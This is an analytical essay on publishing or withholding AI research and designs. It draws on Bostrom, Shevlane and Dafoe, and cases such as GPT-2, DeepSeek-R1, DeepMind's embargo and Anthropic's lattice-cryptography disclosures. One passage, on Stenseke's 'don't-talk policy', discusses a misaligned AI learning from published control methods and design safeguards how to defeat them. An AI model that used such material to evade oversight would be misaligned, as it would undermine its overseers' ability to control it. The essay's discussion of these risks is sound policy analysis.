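Secrecy also has drawbacks. An author who doesn't show a design to anyone gets no criticism, and may spend years on something a specialist could have ruled out in an afternoon. Safety researchers also need to know what kind of system they are trying to make safe. Bostrom suggests that outsiders may help safety work more than capabilities work, because developers get frequent, objective feedback on how capable a system is but can more easily deceive themselves about its safety. Outsiders may also care more about safety,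 because they don't profit from the system's performance.

One possible compromise is to publish the evidence without the parts that would help others build the system. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes a four-level scale for this, in which one level is public release with prompts, weights or attack details removed. This suits a study of how a model behaves, but it is harder to apply to a bare design, which has no experimental evidence and consists mostly of what the author might want to hide. Showing the design privately to a few competent people first is simpler and would probably catch most of the ideas that don't work.

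Bostrom's conclusion depends on timing. If advanced AI is still far off, an idea published now would have spread anyway by the time the race becomes dangerous, so early openness brings benefits and does little harm. A developer could start out open and become secretive later, so its early openness would not guarantee that it would share the benefits of advanced AI. Bostrom was writing when the leading companies published most of their research, and the case for early openness is weaker if advanced AI is now much closer. The value of openness also depends on whose interests count. Faster progress could greatly benefit people alive today, but someone who gives equal weight to future generations would care more about avoiding a catastrophe.

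### Who gains and who can respond

Shevlane and Dafoe offer a way to compare the harm a publication may cause with the protection it may provide. They ask whether attackers could understand and apply the knowledge, whether they would have obtained it anyway, and whether defenders could do anything useful with it.

The first two conditions are hard to meet together, because a group with few skills can't use a difficult paper and a group with excellent researchers may not need it. The groups that benefit most are in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", good enough to apply the idea but not to discover it. For an AGI design, the zone probably contains well-funded companies and state laboratories that have plenty of computing power but are somewhat behind in research. A hobbyist gains little, and a leading company may already have tried the idea.

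Shevlane and Dafoe mostly discuss deliberate misuse, but they suggest that the framework also applies to careless users. The best defence against careless use may be to fix the technology itself, possibly before publication. A designer could look for a way to make the system controllable and publish it with the design, although it is hard to show that a safeguard works on a system nobody has built.

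Shevlane and Dafoe object to the argument that publishing does no harm because another group will soon publish the same thing. Researchers often make this argument, and the rediscovery calculation seems to support it. Shevlane and Dafoe think authors should ignore it and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. Otherwise, each of ten groups can justify publishing by pointing to the other nine.

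In this calculation, if ten groups would all publish, one author's silence delays the idea by about ten weeks. If nine of the ten agree to withhold it, the idea stays unpublished until the tenth group releases it, which takes two years on average. A shared rule can therefore delay an idea much longer than one author's silence can, but only if most of the groups follow it.

### Why software vulnerabilities are a poor guide

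People who favour publication often borrow their arguments from computer security, as several did in the 2019 debate over OpenAI's language model GPT-2. A researcher who finds a flaw in a program usually warns the maker before publishing. This works well because the maker can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Attackers might also have found the flaw without the publication, since finding one is usually easier than making a scientific discovery.

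AI misuse often exploits human habits, which are harder to fix than software flaws. Shevlane and Dafoe describe criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone. The fraud relied on people recognising each other by voice, a habit too useful to give up. Software that detects fake voices might help, but it could require monitoring calls, and attackers can train their systems to avoid detection. Nuclear technology is a more extreme case, because plans for a uranium centrifuge don't help anyone build better shelters against a nuclear attack.

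The analogy fits an AGI design even less well, because there is no flawed product to repair and no maker to warn. The nearest equivalent would be to show the design privately to a leading AI company, but that company would also be among those most able to build it.

Computer security still offers some support for openness. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) reports that security researchers overwhelmingly favour developing and studying tools that people can also misuse, because the same tools protect dissidents and journalists and because reducing a harm requires understanding it. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) recommends that estimates of marginal risk allow for new defences, which open models may help to build.

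Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that, in a significant fraction of cases, publishing AI research does more to help misuse than to prevent it. They reasoned from examples and did not measure the fraction. They also deliberately left out other benefits of publication, such as economic growth and scientific progress, so publication could increase misuse and still be worthwhile.

### The "don't-talk policy"

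A recent philosophical argument concerns what an AI might learn from published research, rather than what people might build with it. *Counter-productivity and suspicion* (Stenseke, 2025) defends two arguments for not talking about the "AGI control problem", which is how to control a superintelligent AI whose goals may conflict with human interests. The first is that a misaligned AI could learn from published control methods how to defeat them. The second is that openly discussing how to control AI may make humanity look threatening, and so make a hostile response more likely. In *Don't talk about the AGI control problem*, a post about the paper, Stenseke recalls thinking of the first argument about ten years earlier and dismissing it as silly.

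Stenseke rejects the objections to the two arguments but reaches no firm conclusion on whether people should adopt the policy. These positions are compatible because the arguments give only "pro tanto" support, meaning they count in favour of silence but other considerations may outweigh them. Silence would stop researchers from correcting each other's mistakes or persuading others to work on the problem. It would also come late, since language models can learn from decades of public discussion. And a superintelligent AI might work out the control methods for itself, in which case secrecy would achieve little.

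The paper is about controlling an AI rather than building one, so it doesn't directly answer the LessWrong writer's question. It becomes relevant if a design includes its own safeguards. Publishing them would let human experts look for weaknesses before anybody built the system, but the system might later learn about the same weaknesses from the published text. Stenseke's first argument is therefore a reason to keep the safeguards secret even if the rest of the design is public. Bostrom would do nearly the opposite, because he sees the clearest benefit in openness about safety techniques and argues that openness about the underlying science makes the race closer.

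## Designs published and designs withheld

The risk a published design adds depends partly on how soon others would have had it anyway. A few cases since 2019 give some idea of this, because in each a developer released part of its work and withheld another part, at least for a while.

| Case | Made public | Kept back | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | the design and the smallest model | the larger models | up to nine months |
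| OpenAI's o1, 2024 | access to the model | the training method | about four months, until DeepSeek published its own |
| Google DeepMind's rules, reported in 2025 | less sensitive papers | some papers on generative AI | six months |
| Anthropic's lattice papers, 2026 | the full results | nothing, after a private review | two weeks |
| Weaknesses in current cryptography, 2026 | the fact that they exist | the methods | no end date |

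### GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, in February 2019. It published the weights of a version with 124 million parameters and a paper on the design. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) explains that OpenAI held back the larger versions because people might use them to write fake news, impersonate others in emails or automate abuse on social media. According to Bommasani and colleagues, OpenAI also withheld the training data, and hoped to gain time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt. OpenAI released a version with 355 million parameters in May. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that it released four sizes over nine months.

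In August 2019, before OpenAI had released the largest version of GPT-2, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two computer scientists from Brown University, released their own model with 1.5 billion parameters. They had followed the published description, collected similar web pages and used about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. The design and a modest budget were therefore enough to replace the missing weights in about six months. Withheld weights can also leak. Those of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, leaked in 2022, 12 days after its developer first offered access through a hosted service.

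OpenAI reported "minimal evidence of misuse so far" and gave this as one reason for releasing the larger models. Perhaps the original worry was exaggerated, or GPT-2 wrote too badly to be worth misusing. Some misuse may also have gone unnoticed, since a fake review written by GPT-2 looks much like one written by a person.

GPT-2's design probably mattered more than its weights. The model was mostly a larger version of one OpenAI had described in 2018, and the GPT-2 paper showed that a bigger model trained on more text could attempt tasks it had never been trained for. The weights were soon out of date, but this result encouraged developers to build the much larger models that followed.

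### o1 and DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI made o1 available in September 2024 but did not publish its training method. It said that it had used reinforcement learning, and it hid the model's full reasoning from users. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a model of comparable ability, and a method for training it.

DeepSeek started from V3, its general-purpose model. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, explains that the company first trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, without worked examples of reasoning. The model attempted problems with checkable answers and earned rewards by simple rules, for example when its answer was correct or its program ran properly. It also had to put its reasoning in a set format.

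The training algorithm was GRPO, which Tencent later used for its translation model. It turns each answer's reward r into an advantage over the other answers to the same problem:

advantage = (r − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose two of eight answers are correct and earn 1, while the others earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all eight answers are right or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from that problem. Nobody has to write out a solution or grade the steps.

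R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and switched between languages. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a longer procedure for R1 itself. DeepSeek first collected thousands of examples of readable reasoning, then ran reinforcement learning with an extra reward for keeping to one language. It next fine-tuned on about 800,000 samples, which combined the best of the resulting model's answers with examples of other tasks such as writing. A final round of reinforcement learning aimed to make the model more helpful and less harmful.

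DeepSeek had fine-tuned six smaller models from the Qwen and Llama families on R1's answers. Other groups quickly built on DeepSeek's work. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, started a project called Open-R1 to rebuild the training data and code that DeepSeek had not released. Researchers at Berkeley reproduced the basic effect in a small model that solved number puzzles, for about $30 of computing. ML-Master, an agent that competed on MLE-bench, also used R1.

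The four months between o1 and R1 are a poor measure of how long a secret lasts. OpenAI may have had its method well before it released o1. Rivals also learned from the release that the approach worked, and Conjecture's policy treats that kind of hint as hazardous. DeepSeek already had an important ingredient, GRPO, which it had published in early 2024, before o1 came out.

Even so, secrecy does not seem to have delayed capable rivals for long. Moonshot, another Chinese company, published a similar method for its Kimi k1.5 model in the same week as DeepSeek. The rediscovery calculation suggests that weaker groups might have waited much longer for the method without these papers. Once they had it, they could try it cheaply, as the Berkeley project showed.

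### Google DeepMind's publication rules

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) summarises the changes as a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. The company wanted to stop competitors from benefiting from its research. The rules particularly affected papers that might expose weaknesses in its products or reveal commercially valuable techniques. DeepMind replied that it was still committed to publishing and that the new policy would preserve its teams' ability to contribute to the field.

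Demis Hassabis, who led the company at the time, had given a safety reason for caution two months earlier. In Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025), he accepted that openness speeds up progress but asked how to stop "bad actors" from using general-purpose technology for harm. In January 2026, he told Albergotti in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* (2026) that less open research was one of the limits on how fast AI could scale. Albergotti adds that such limits might act as natural guardrails.

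Both motives favour withholding a powerful training technique, so the embargo alone can't show which mattered more. The company's treatment of papers about weaknesses in its products is better evidence. Such a paper can help attackers, but it also warns users and helps other developers avoid the same fault, while the company has a commercial interest in withholding it.

A six-month embargo is also longer than the gap between the releases of o1 and R1. If rivals can work out a technique that fast, they may publish it before the embargo ends and get the credit DeepMind would have received for publishing first.

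Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the Norwegian start-up Iris.ai, warned in The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) that the restrictions would make projects like AlphaFold less likely to reach outside researchers. She may be right, although start-ups like hers benefit from free research.

The rules may also have made it harder for DeepMind to keep staff. In the second quarter of 2023, it hired about 12 researchers and engineers for each one who left, but in the third quarter of 2026 it hired only about two, according to figures from the data company Zeki in Nolan's article. Zeki suggests that the publication rules contributed, but rivals were also offering a lot of money and shares in companies about to go public. Of those who left in the past year, 60% went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI, and an embargo on papers doesn't stop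 them from taking what they know with them.

By late 2026 the leading American laboratories were more willing to publish what their models had found than how the models had been trained. Anthropic, for example, published the full mathematics in its lattice papers but had not released the Claude models that produced it.

### How much ideas matter without scale

The author of a speculative design usually has little computing power. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence on how much such an author's idea is likely to matter. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had estimated in 2024 that better algorithms reduced the computation needed to train a language model to a given level of performance by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out which ideas were responsible.

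The researchers took a small modern transformer, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more computation it needed to reach the same error. Most components changed this by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains, including the one from replacing the LSTM, an older type of network, gave a factor of 21.7. When the researchers tested the changes together, the gain was only 7.9, because the improvements partly overlapped. Including estimates from other research for three untested improvements raised the total to about 76, still far short of 22,000.

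Most of the remaining gain seems to come from ideas that work better at larger scales. The researchers trained transformers and LSTMs of several sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and the transformer's advantage grew as the models improved. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach one level of error, and 29 times as much to reach a lower level.

An invented example shows why this happens. Suppose that with computation C the avoidable error is C^(−0.06) for an LSTM and C^(−0.08) for a transformer. The transformer then matches the LSTM using only C^0.75, so it saves a factor of C^0.25. Each time the budget grows 10,000-fold, the saving grows tenfold.

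Gundlach and colleagues extended their measured trends to the computing budgets of 2023 and got a total gain of about 3,360:

| Source of the gain | Factor |
|---|---|
| Switching from LSTMs to transformers | 352 |
| Better balance between model size and amount of training text | 3.7 |
| All the other changes, including estimates from other research | 2.6 |

The first two account for 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale, which suits gains that multiply. These figures depend on a long extrapolation, because the test models were thousands of times smaller than the leading models of 2023. A small error in the LSTM's trend would change the total considerably. The study stops at 2023, so it leaves out reasoning models and the training methods behind them.

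If the pattern holds, most new designs will bring small gains, and someone with a few processors will struggle to recognise the rare exceptional one. A design that becomes valuable only at large scale may look ordinary, or even worse than existing designs, in a small test. This lowers the risk that a hobbyist's post will set off a race. But if the design is exceptional, the companies with the most computing power will gain the most from it. Google's researchers published the transformer design in 2017, but they already had good translation results to show.

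*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025), which Scher cites, seems to support the opposite conclusion. Half of the 36 innovations it analyses would have been possible even if nobody could use more computation than it took to train GPT-2. But Barnett doesn't weight the innovations by how much they helped, so that half could be mostly small improvements.

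Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, ask how much developers gain from secret techniques. They compared the scores of 809 language models on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge and reasoning, and separated the effects of computation, release date and developer. Computation explained 80–90% of the performance of the best models. The computation behind the top-scoring model grew about 5,000-fold over the period, while progress shared by all developers was equivalent to only a 7.5-fold increase in computation.

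Techniques mattered more for small models. Some developers needed up to 61 times as much computation as others to get the same results. Among the major developers, the computation needed to reach a fixed, fairly low score fell by a factor of 50. A published technique may therefore do little to advance the best models but greatly reduce the computation needed for existing abilities, which matters if the concern is misuse by people with small budgets.

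This is hard to reconcile with the finding of Gundlach and colleagues that small developers gained little from new algorithms. The results probably differ partly because Mertens and colleagues count everything that makes a developer efficient, including better data and learning from a stronger model's answers, while Gundlach and colleagues mostly tested changes to the network and how it trains. The figures Mertens and colleagues give for individual developers are also correlations, so a high figure doesn't prove that the company has a secret method.

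### The lattice papers

The most careful disclosure among these cases concerned cryptography. A large quantum computer could break today's encryption, so NIST, the US standards agency, has approved replacements. Two of them, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points, here in hundreds of dimensions. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, notes that Chrome, Safari, Signal and iMessage already use or support ML-KEM.

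Anthropic had some experience with disclosures of this kind. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described an attack on HAWK, a candidate for a future signature standard, and another on a shortened version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected any system in use. The company still asked outside academics to check the results, sent advance copies to government and industry, and coordinated with HAWK's developers, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI Finds New Weaknesses in Cryptographic Algorithms, Anthropic Says* (2026).

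The November results came closer to real systems because Claude had found a quantum algorithm for some of the structured lattice problems on which the NIST standards depend. Anthropic shared drafts with independent cryptographers and the US government on 16 November and published the papers on 30 November. Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, reports that in the days before publication, rumours spread that an AI company could break widely used encryption. Several of the cryptographers who received the drafts belonged to the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new panel of 21 specialists that published its assessment the same day as the papers.

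CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concludes that the attack needs vastly more computation than earlier ones, which are already far beyond practical reach. Even 2^1000 quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, would be far too few to break the weakest versions of the standards. The result describes how the computation needed grows as the lattices get larger. As an invented example, suppose an old attack takes 2^n steps and a new one takes n^(10 log₂ n), where n measures the size of the lattice's structured parts. At n = 256, the size in both standards, the old attack takes 2^256 steps and the new one 2^640. At n = 4,096, they take 2^4096 and 2^1440, so the new attack is much faster, but neither standard uses such a large n.

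CIRG expects the attack to improve but does not know whether improvements will ever threaten the standards. It recommends continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography, combining schemes based on different mathematics, and designing systems so that a broken scheme is easy to replace. Ryan advised organisations that already use the new standards to do nothing for now, because a rushed change could introduce mistakes. On 3 December, NIST (2026) said it remained confident in its standards and urged everyone who had not yet switched to do so faster.

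Two weeks of private review could be useful here because the result was precise. Specialists could check the proofs, estimate the resources needed to attack a particular system and tell its operators what to do. Reviewers of an untested AGI design couldn't say how well it would work without building it, and they would have no users to warn.

Cryptographers also had a reason to hurry, because an attacker can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them years later. Each month of warning protects messages people haven't yet sent. Delaying a speculative design gives comparable protection only if somebody uses the time to work on safeguards.

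Anthropic withheld details of a more dangerous finding. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). They had reported the weaknesses to the US government and were withholding the methods and the exact dates of discovery. Both planned to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that US agencies had already said the discoveries did not present an "immediate and widespread threat".

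The companies had to reveal that the weaknesses existed in order to persuade people to replace the affected systems. But attackers learn from the announcement that there is something to find, much as rivals learned from o1 that its training method worked. Two companies had already found such weaknesses separately, so others may too. Withholding the methods makes sense mainly because defenders can use the extra time to switch.

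### Harms that are hard to trace

Misuse of a published idea is much harder to trace than misuse of a particular model, because an investigator can search for the model's output. If a criminal uses a model that a small company trained with a variant of GRPO, nobody is likely to connect the crime with DeepSeek's paper. Even if somebody did, to judge the paper's effect they would have to know whether the company would have found another method without it. The benefits are equally hard to trace, since a safety researcher who learns from a paper may never cite it.

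Three cases are also far too few to rule out rare harms. Even if publishing GPT-2's design, R1's method and the lattice papers had caused no serious harm, and these were a random sample of publications, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as 63%. At that rate, three harmless cases in a row would occur about 5% of the time (0.37³). Ruling out a rate of one in a thousand with the same confidence would take about 3,000 harmless cases.

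These cases aren't a random sample either. People remember GPT-2 and R1 because the ideas worked, while thousands of failed designs have disappeared without anybody studying their effects. Methods that companies have kept secret are missing too, which makes secrets look shorter-lived than they are. In every case, the published work came from a well-funded laboratory with results to show. An outsider with an untested design would first have to persuade somebody to build it.
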